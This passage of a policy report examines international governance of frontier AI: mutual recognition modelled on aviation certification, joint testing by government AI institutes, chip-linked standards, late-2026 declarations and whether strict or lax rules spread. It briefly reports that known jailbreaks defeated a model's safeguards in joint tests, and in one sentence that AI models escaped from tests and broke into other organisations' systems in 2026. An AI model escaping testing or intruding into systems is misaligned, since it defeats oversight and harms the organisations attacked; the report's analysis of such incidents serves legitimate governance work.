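In a purely American project, Congress could raise or lower the standard by changing the law. Allies would need to put the board in the treaty and decide who appoints its members. If appointments followed Forethought's voting shares, Washington could choose most of the members, and on a total of 77 votes it could also abolish the board by amending the treaty. If reducing the board's powers required every founder's consent, the most cautious founder could block any such change. The board should still be able to replace outdated tests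 on its own authority, as the French regulator did for ITER's vacuum vessel. The founders' veto would then protect the board's power to stop the project without preventing it from updating its methods.

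## Common standards, mutual recognition and joint testing

Even a project with well-designed voting rules would have to operate alongside its members' own laws. Its contractors would still sell other models in Europe and America, and EU officials would have to decide whether to accept a test carried out in London. Governments have several ways to make their rules compatible without adopting a single shared law, and regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks have used them for decades.

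### Five tools

| Tool | What the partners agree | Who checks | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | One text, which each of them adopts | Each country's own regulator | Regulators apply the same words differently, or later amendments drift apart |
| Shared minimum | A floor that each of them may exceed | Each country, sometimes with inspections by the others | The floor is low, or nobody verifies that members meet it |
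| Technical standards | How to measure or manage something | The company itself or an accredited auditor | They take years to write and cover procedures more than results |
| Mutual recognition | To accept one another's tests or approvals | The regulator that examines the product first | That regulator misses a danger and the others rely on it |
| Joint testing | To test the same system and compare results | The testing bodies | A bad result has no consequences |

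New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53 but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which shows how quickly copied rules can diverge. The International Space Station's "meet or exceed" rule sets a shared minimum, and NASA made it work by certifying the whole station.

Technical standards supply details that laws leave out. A law might require a company to test for dangerous capabilities, and a standard would specify how many attempts the testers make, what tools the model gets and how to score the results. Once European standards for frontier models exist, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Following the Code of Practice does not create this presumption.

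A company can meet a standard and still have a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. An auditor can certify that a company does these things and never find out whether its model helps people make weapons.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites one database of more than 1,400 standards related to AI and another of over 200 American laws and regulations, and argues that companies no longer know which ones to follow. It proposes deliberate overlap, for example by having several countries write the same standard into their own laws. This would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a convenient regulator. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and large companies have an interest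 in dealing with fewer sets of rules, but the shared standard could just as well be strict.

In the weaker form of mutual recognition, a British laboratory tests a product against EU rules and the EU accepts the result. In the stronger form, the EU accepts the product because it meets British rules. Both forms require trust in the foreign tester, and the stronger form also requires trust in the foreign rules. Establishing that trust takes work. Before the US medicines regulator agreed to rely on European inspections of drug factories, it assessed every EU country's inspectorate separately, and it did not finish until 2019.

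### How America and Europe recognise each other's aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, its design needs a type certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing first, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies an Airbus first. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the other authority then "validates" the certificate. It examines new or unusual features and points where American and European requirements differ, accepts the first authority's findings on everything else, and issues its own certificate.

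This arrangement saves a manufacturer from proving twice that a wing is strong enough. It works because the two authorities would ask for much the same proof, having spent decades aligning their technical requirements. They still check each other's work and settle disagreements through joint boards.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate the same month. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

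EASA had left the detailed assessment of MCAS to the FAA. Boeing had presented the software as an extension of an existing system, so European engineers did not see it as a new feature they should examine. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible did not know this.

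In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. EASA had therefore relied on an FAA finding that depended heavily on the manufacturer.

On 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, EASA suspended the aircraft's flights in Europe. The FAA did so a day later. EASA then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return:

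- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself and delegate none of this to the FAA.
- EASA would carry out a broader review of the design, going beyond MCAS.
- Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough.
- Pilots had to receive adequate training.

European pilots flew their own tests of the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021. EASA let crews switch off a distracting false alarm, which the FAA had not done, and temporarily banned the use of autopilot for one kind of landing approach. It also announced that it would examine future American designs more closely.

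The agreement survived. EASA could ground the aircraft and review it afresh without leaving the agreement, because it had kept both the legal power to issue and suspend its own certificates and enough engineers to use that power.

### What partners could recognise in AI

Frontier models have no equivalent of a type certificate yet, so regulators would have to start by accepting each other's evidence rather than each other's decisions. The AI Office could, for example, accept a test by Britain's AISI as the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice normally requires, and still judge the model's overall risk itself.

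Even this would be harder for frontier AI than for aircraft. EASA can concentrate on novel features because new aircraft mostly resemble earlier ones. A new frontier model may have dangerous abilities that no earlier model had, and nobody can identify the part of the model that contains them. Developers also keep changing models after release, so a test result could be out of date within weeks.

The history of MCAS suggests that a regulator should find out how much of its partner's evidence comes from the developer. Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from their developers. An allied regulator that accepted an American assessment based on a company's own tests would depend on that company as EASA depended on Boeing.

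Many governments also lack the skills that mutual recognition depends on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led expert group with a Cambridge co-leader, examined the public arrangements of 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on published information, so it may have missed classified work, but partners cannot easily rely on tests they know nothing about.

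**California's rule for federal equivalents.** SB 53 already contains a one-way form of recognition, limited to incident reports. It works as follows:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
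2. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal text instead.
3. As long as the developer does so, it complies with California's reporting duty. If it breaches the federal requirements, it also breaches SB 53.
4. If the federal text no longer meets the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

This design is clever because it spares developers a duplicate report while letting California still penalize them. It could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it. Like EASA, the state can stop relying on its partner if the partner lowers its standards. But the federal text doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state might not learn of an incident.

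A similar rule could work between allies. A shared project might send one incident report to a common office, which would pass it to every partner at once. Each partner could still penalise a missing or false report under its own law. The EU and the American states would first have to change their rules to accept reports made this way.

### The network of testing institutes

Regulators can rely on one another's tests only if two competent teams testing the same model get similar results. Government testing institutes have been trying to find out whether they do. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the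 United Kingdom as coordinator. Like the American institute, the network dropped "safety" from its name. The new name describes its remit more accurately, since members work on how to measure and test advanced AI but do not set limits on risk or approve models.

| Joint exercise | Leaders | What the members tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method could change the results |
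| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models (models anyone can download), in ten languages | Safeguards were not equally robust in every language |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Testers need to study the steps an agent takes as well as its final result |

The second exercise was the largest test of safeguards. The members wrote or translated more than 6,000 prompts in languages including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers and did not always agree. The members concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to each culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions. A regulator that saw only the English results could have overestimated how safe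 the models were in other languages.

In the third exercise, the members mainly studied how to test agents and did not try to rank the models. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the results also depend on which tools they have and how many attempts they get. An agent may also fail a task because of a fault in the test environment, and someone who looked only at the final score would mistake that failure for a sign of safety.

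This work was useful groundwork, but none of it put pressure on a developer. The first two exercises used models that anyone could already download, and no member had agreed to act on the results. The published reports on the second and third exercises name nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

In 2024, American and British testers jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. Anthropic still released the model, as it was entitled to do. A shared project could adopt joint testing and attach a consequence to the results, for instance by requiring its safety board to respond in writing to the joint test report before staff use a model.

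Unlike mutual recognition, joint testing also lets each regulator see for itself which features deserve attention. If EASA's engineers had worked alongside the FAA's on MCAS, they would not have needed to guess. But joint testing requires every partner to have its own skilled testers and access to the model, and a country worried about leaks may refuse that access.

### Tying standards to chips and trade

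Agreed standards are easy to ignore if doing so has no consequences. Three proposals would therefore make access to chips or markets depend on a country's AI rules.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and stop non-members from undermining the rules. O'Keefe thinks states would not let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. The body would instead publish common standards, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering, and each member would write them into its own law. The standards would apply only to models with dangerous capabilities, leaving the rest to national policy.

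International experts would inspect members, and members would review one another. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Benefits such as subsidised access to models would compensate countries for the cost of complying.

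Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency check each country's rules for frontier AI and certify the countries that pass. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. To enforce this, governments would first record every such chip in a registry under a unique number. Later they would track chips from owner to owner and audit them at random, and eventually they would build controls into the hardware.

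Belfield also describes a way to look for secret training runs. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that replies too late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled nuclear good, so there are few companies to watch. But Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would matter much less if developers no longer needed so many chips, and that it could take decades to build.

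*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes enforcing standards through broad trade restrictions. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of their airlines. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

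A trade ban would affect countries that don't need frontier chips but sell software or cars abroad. It would also be much harder to enforce than a chip ban. A customs officer can identify a shipment of chips, but cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design a gearbox. As AI use spreads, almost any product could fall under the ban, and importers would be tempted to accept doubtful assurances that products comply.

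All three proposals work best against a country that depends on the others, but the United States is in a much stronger position. It designs the leading AI chips and has the largest developers, and the allies that could withhold chips or chipmaking machines rely on American protection. An agreement that let the United States judge other countries' rules when none of them could realistically sanction it would do little to raise safety standards for frontier AI.

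A shared project would add a conflict of interest. O'Keefe expects the system to work best when private companies build frontier AI and governments supervise them in good faith, and warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own projects. If the main chip-producing countries jointly owned the model, they would be inspecting themselves. Outside inspectors, perhaps from countries with no share in the project, would be better suited to inspecting it.

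### The initiatives of late 2026

Between September and early December 2026, governments launched or promoted four initiatives on international AI safety rules. None of them is legally binding.

| Initiative | Main content | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September) | Mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution | 21 countries and the European Commission | Political statement |
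| Technology Stability Board | A global body for AI safety | Canada, which has discussed it with other G7 members | Proposal |
| Paris Call (9 November) | A common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts and protection for whistleblowers | Nine governments and at least nine companies | Political commitments without sanctions |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use of AI for good | The United Kingdom | A goal for its G20 presidency in 2027 |

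The September call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is one page long. Besides testing, its signatories want qualified outsiders to have enough access to assess the risks, and countries in every region to have access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of capability. They do not specify the levels or what the states would do when they met.

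The first list had 20 countries, and a day later there were 21. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Of the nine founders in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands were on the first list.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, have both promoted the idea of a global board. By September, Solomon had talked to other ministers about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). By 3 December, he was calling the matter urgent and wanted to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

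The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board agrees on standards for banks and other financial firms and reviews how its members apply them, but its recommendations are not legally binding. If Canada copied it, the new body would set shared minimum standards and use peer review to check how members apply them. It would resemble the central body in "Chips for Peace", but without control over chips. Financial regulators could apply what they agreed through strong domestic laws. Canada and several of its likely partners have no such laws for frontier AI.

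**The Paris Call** is the most detailed of the four. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to creating a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promise a shared public repository, which could contain testing tools and results, and see a role for the network of testing institutes in making results comparable.

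Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover even a model that a shared project never released. The signatories also commit to complying with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A government could use this wording to accept a partner's standard instead of writing its own.

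Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) noted that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration.

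The Dutch government lists nine countries as founders of Forethought: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. News reports counted six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies rather than nine. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta did not. Of the nine founding countries, only Canada and the Netherlands had joined both the September call and the Paris Call when each was published.

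**The Manchester Compact.** Britain, which has no frontier AI statute, hopes to win over countries that signed neither text. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China and offered to act as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He also planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

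The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could cover nearly all frontier development. But the G20 works by consensus, so Underdal's law would fully apply. The technical work may be more useful than the compact. AISI's draft standards are due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Willing countries could adopt those standards even if the G20 never agreed on a compact.

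The four initiatives overlap heavily. The three that have a published list of aims all include independent evaluation and incident reporting, so governments could start with those two. The largest gap is that none of the texts defines when a developer must stop.

### Washington's objections

The Trump administration has repeatedly objected to international AI rules. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, senior State Department official Jacob Helberg argued that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, meaning that countries should contribute to new breakthroughs through partnerships between free-market economies.

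At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. He also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump rejected global regulation again on 19 November while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

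These objections combine a fear of lost growth with a refusal to let outsiders control American technology. The second concern is somewhat persuasive against the institution proposed in the September call. Most UN members have no frontier developers, so they could vote for strict limits that would affect them little and fall mostly on American companies. The concern is much less persuasive against mutual recognition, since each regulator keeps its powers and can withdraw its trust, as EASA did.

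The administration is open to some cooperation. On 20 September, two days before Trump's speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal did not address chip export controls, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept. Bessent also took part in the Paris meeting in November, although the United States did not sign the declaration.

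Allies would therefore be most likely to get American agreement by asking for specific exchanges between governments, such as incident alerts or joint tests of cyber capabilities, and presenting them as security measures. These exchanges would give allies better information about a shared project's models, but they would still need a clause in the project's own treaty to require a halt after a bad test result.

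## Whether strict or lax rules spread between jurisdictions

Even if Washington never signs a common standard, national rules could grow more alike, because companies and lawmakers respond to what other countries require. Theories differ on whether the rules would become looser or stricter. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules to attract companies or keep pace with rivals. Under the "California effect" and the "Brussels effect", companies follow one large market's strict rules everywhere, and other governments may then adopt similar rules.

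### Where the two predictions come from

The idea of a race to the bottom began as a complaint about American company law. A corporation could register in one state and do business in all the others, so New Jersey and later Delaware competed for registrations by offering lenient rules. In 1933, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". AI developers could similarly train their models wherever the rules were weakest. Governments may also loosen rules when no company is threatening to leave, because they fear a rival country will get ahead.

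The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met its limits rather than lose such a large market. Once they could build cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. German manufacturers that exported to California even supported stricter limits in Europe.

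The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended this idea to the EU and named it the Brussels effect. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Bradford showed it in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection, and online hate speech.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. The paper distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. The EU's 2018 data protection law had both effects. One study cited in the paper found that 58 per cent of popular websites gave Americans the rights to delete their data and take it elsewhere, and six countries, including Japan, soon adopted similar rules.

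### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford expects a jurisdiction's rules to spread if it meets five conditions:

1. It has a large market.
2. It has the capacity to write and enforce good rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. Whatever it regulates cannot easily move out of its reach.
5. Companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world than to make several.

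The EU's market is large enough for its AI rules to spread to other jurisdictions. Using three rough methods, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated its share of the global AI market at 15 to 22 per cent. They add that for rules to spread, the same companies must also serve many countries. The EU's rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, while its rules on metals did not, because metal companies are mostly regional. Frontier AI is more like chemicals, since a few companies sell the same models almost everywhere.

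Enforcement has turned out weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung expected in 2022. They credited the EU with high regulatory capacity, but warned that companies could ignore the rules even inside Europe without competent enforcement. The AI Office still has too few people who can evaluate models.

The EU still has the strictest rules that apply to frontier models in general. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter ones, but that now looks less certain. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. A company that had met this requirement for American customers would probably not prepare a less thoroughly tested model for Europeans, so the "Washington effect" would be to tighten rules.

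The AI Act applies to models sold in Europe even if they were trained on another continent, so developers who want to sell there cannot avoid it by moving their training runs. European users are also unlikely to go abroad for their AI, so developers cannot easily reach them outside the rules. Developers can respond by releasing models late in Europe or not at all, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

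Whether selling one version worldwide is cheaper than selling two depends on what a rule requires. In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company compares what it would earn outside the EU under each option. Suppose a developer has sales of €10 billion a year outside the EU. Offering the EU-compliant version there would lose it 2 per cent of those sales, because that version refuses more requests, and add €50 million in running costs, for a total cost of €250 million. If a second version needed €400 million of separate training and testing, the developer would sell the EU version worldwide. If it could create the second version by switching off a filter for €5 million, it would sell both versions.

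Rules that affect the early stages of development are the most likely to spread. A developer won't train a frontier model twice to avoid a rule about training data, but it can easily vary a filter or a waiting list by country. It can also send its full model report only to the EU AI Office.

Test results are harder to confine to one market. If a developer tests a model for Europe and finds that it can help make a biological weapon, that finding also bears on the model it sells in California, where the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

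In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the AI Office can influence this cost. If every evaluation report listed the model version, the testers' access, their methods and the dangers they looked for, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the report without repeating the work. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and companies will have to prepare several packages. Christoph expects a common format to appeal mainly to countries that import AI. Countries that hope to build AI may prefer their own system, even if it is more expensive, because it trains local evaluators. This seriously limits the format's appeal, since the United States builds most frontier models.

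The 2022 analysis found a de facto Brussels effect likely for some general-purpose models. The likelihood depended partly on whether the final Act would cover them, which it does, and on whether compliance would require changes early in training. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. Both forecasts could be right, since a company might test its model once for the whole world and still vary its safeguards by country.

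### Product rules and production rules

In the 1990s the political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained why some rules survive international competition better than others. A product rule governs the product itself, such as which chemicals a toy may contain. A country can keep out toys that break the rule, so foreign manufacturers comply, and their governments have reason to accept a strict common standard in return for market access.

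A production rule governs how a company makes a product. Steel from a dirty furnace can be identical to steel from a clean one, and trade rules often make it difficult to block imports based on how they were made. A country that requires clean furnaces raises its own manufacturers' costs while foreign competitors sell the same steel for less. Its government then comes under pressure to relax the rule.

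Safety rules for frontier models include both types, and some fall between them:

| Rule | Type | Can a country enforce it by controlling sales? | Likely direction under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Product | Yes, by demanding the results and repeating the tests | Stricter |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Production, with an effect on the product | Partly, because tests can show what a model knows | Stricter for models on sale |
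| Security and monitoring during training | Production | Only by inspecting records or premises | Looser, unless a later sale depends on it |
| Limits on internal deployment | Production | Not if the company never sells the model | Looser |

Governments can apply rules about how a product is made to anyone who sells it in their market. The EU, for example, now charges importers of steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. Under the Commission's view that a provider's duties begin with the main training run, a company that wanted to sell an AI model in the EU would similarly have to show how it had managed risks during training. If the courts reject that view, companies will have much less commercial reason to follow the rules on training.

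Internal deployment is the hardest case for spreading strict rules. Limits on it could slow a developer's own research, which a government worried about a race most wants to avoid. Customers cannot see whether the developer obeyed the limits, and a foreign regulator may not know that the model exists. A shared project that kept its best model in-house would therefore depend most on the rules that competition is most likely to weaken. Its members would have to write these rules into the treaty because they could not expect the Brussels effect to produce them.

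Scharpf also recognised that buyers sometimes reward strict rules, for instance when a tough bank regulator makes a country's banks more trustworthy. Governments and hospitals might similarly pay more for a model from a company with excellent security. This incentive exists only when a model has buyers and they can tell good security from bad.

### Signs of rules becoming stricter

The best evidence that European rules influence American developers is that most of the leading ones signed the EU's Code of Practice. Their signatures show that they would rather accept the Code than lose European customers or argue with the AI Office about other ways to comply. How much they changed their practices is less clear, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared. The duties the Code added, such as giving a regulator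 unredacted reports, are also among the easiest to apply only in Europe.

The signatures also do not show that the companies agree with the EU. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford's theory for treating compliance as approval of European values when companies may only be managing risk. Their motive affects how long the effect lasts, because a company that complies only to keep its customers will do less if the rules become weaker or enforcement fails.

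There is some evidence that the EU AI Act influences companies it does not bind. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported that nearly half the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. But a company can cite a law without doing what it requires, and the finding covers only companies that chose to mention the Act. It provides little evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

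American state laws are a test of the de jure effect. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a note from a law firm, describes a "striking resemblance" between several California laws and the AI Act. These laws include SB 53 and others that require companies to describe their training data, to tell users they are talking to a chatbot when it could pass for a person, and to help people identify AI-generated content. The note concludes that companies can plan one compliance programme for both California and the EU.

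Similarity between rules is weak evidence of copying, however. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in President Biden's revoked executive order but not the AI Act. SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, got a stricter frontier AI bill through California's legislature in 2024, before the EU's experts had finished their first draft of the Code, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. CSIS found that many of the same companies and experts helped shape the American and European texts, so the similarities may have a common origin.

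The spread from California to New York is clearer. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but when legislators rewrote it to resemble SB 53, they dropped the bill's ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. Illinois went further than both states by adding audits. A widely copied law can therefore lead one jurisdiction to weaken its plans while giving another a base for stricter rules.

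Siegmann and Anderljung thought state laws might be the most likely route to an EU-like federal law. Companies that must already follow strict state rules may lobby for the same rules nationwide, as happened with many American environmental laws. They found only one EU regulation that had spread through this kind of lobbying, a voluntary scheme for environmental management. Congress now has three serious frontier AI bills, but companies may prefer a weaker federal law that overrides state laws.

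Some of the recent tightening came from governments reacting to the same incidents, which they could do without copying one another. After AI models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the White House obtained its September pledge, the EU questioned developers, and Britain proposed an international compact. Shared alarm can fade sooner than a company's interest in a large market, which lasts as long as the market does.

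### Signs of rules becoming looser

The United States is the clearest case of a country loosening its rules. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting order and justified lighter rules by the need to stay ahead of China, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. A year later it was restricting individual models. Concern about China evidently did not stop the administration from intervening when it saw a security threat, although it avoided general rules.

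The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is weaker evidence. It shows that the EU will delay parts of the Act under pressure, but the frontier rules kept their dates. Delay also made practical sense because companies needed technical standards to comply, and according to Christoph, the standards bodies hoped to publish them in late 2026, after the original August deadline. Many European companies had also asked for a pause, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

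Delays can spread between jurisdictions just as strict rules can. California delayed its law on identifying AI-generated content from January to August 2026, which matched the EU's date for similar duties. The EU then proposed delaying its own duties until 2027, and MoFo Tech asked whether California would follow again. Companies benefit as much from matching late deadlines as from matching early ones.

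The United States has put open and sometimes severe pressure on Europe over its digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November the US commerce secretary linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the United States barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners from entering the country.

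This pressure shows that a government can use trade to spread lax rules as well as strict ones. But most of it concerned online content, competition and taxes, so it does not prove that Washington can change the rules on frontier models. The threat to limit chip exports is especially relevant to a shared project, because partners that depended on American chips might accept weaker safety requirements to keep their supply.

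Competition may also have helped to prevent a frontier AI law in Britain, though the country had no such rules to relax. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Boris Johnson's government adopted a permissive "pro-innovation" approach after Brexit, partly to gain an economic advantage from leaving the EU. But British committees and advisers had favoured existing laws over new AI rules since at least 2016, before Britain left. Ritchie and colleagues add that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so a strict British law would probably not spread as European rules can.

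The United States, Britain, France and Japan did not sign the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, but their absence is a poor guide to how strict those governments are. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. But France is bound by the AI Act, which demands far more than a political statement, and the European Commission's president signed the call. The published text also remained open to other leaders.

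Seven weeks later Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call, which cites the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Their absence from the September call may have reflected diplomacy or timing more than opposition to testing. The United States signed neither text, and Trump rejected international control outright the day after the September call appeared. The American absence is therefore good evidence of opposition to international rules, but not that domestic rules were loosening, since the White House obtained new promises from developers the following week.

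The evidence does not support a general race to the bottom in rules for released frontier models, and it supports a Brussels effect only for some companies and duties. There is much less evidence on internal deployment, where Scharpf's distinction gives more reason to expect rules to weaken. California's requirement that companies report on the risks of internal deployment is a small step toward stricter rules, but it does not limit what they may do.

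### The case against deregulating to win a race

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false promises:

- *A lasting lead.* The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would accept long-term danger for a brief advantage.
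- *Faster innovation.* Clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability and can attract investment, while unclear liability discourages it.
- *Greater security.* Without safeguards, the same technology helps hostile states spread disinformation and small groups make biological weapons. Later it could produce systems that nobody can control.

A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose two rival countries each choose strict or lax rules. A country that chooses lax rules takes some points from its rival, but the extra danger lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. If both choose lax rules, the points they take from each other cancel out, and each loses 4 points from the danger. The table lists a country's score first and its rival's second.

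| Choices | Advantage worth 3 points | Advantage worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One lax, the rival strict | +1, −5 | −1, −3 |
| Both lax | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

When the advantage is worth 3 points, each country does better with lax rules whatever its rival does, and both end up at −4. They need an enforceable agreement to avoid that outcome. When it is worth only 1 point, each does better with strict rules whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement.

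Abiri uses this evidence to argue that a country gains little by dropping its safety rules. If so, a government should keep its rules even if its rivals drop theirs, and countries are racing more because they misjudge the gains than because their rivals force them to. Abiri attributes this mistake to those who benefit from it, since companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. Better domestic politics would then be as much a remedy as a treaty.

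The evidence for a small advantage is mixed. A gap that is narrow on benchmarks can be wider on the hardest tasks, and a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD, without accounting for subsidies and cheaper batteries. A review of environmental rules that Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This supports the claim that safety rules need not do much harm to competitiveness, but not that they often speed up progress.

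Abiri's first point also creates a difficulty for a shared project. If rivals can close a gap that quickly, the long safety pause that Forethought wants the project to be able to take could use up its whole lead. Putting several allies into one project would end the race among them but not the race with China or with companies outside the project, so the members would still feel a shared pressure to loosen their rules.

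### A strict standard without the United States or a modest one with it

An agreement among willing governments can be strict because the reluctant ones stay out. Persuading the United States to join would probably require weaker rules. The economist Scott Barrett found that, for environmental treaties, a modest treaty with full membership can achieve more than a demanding one that few countries join.

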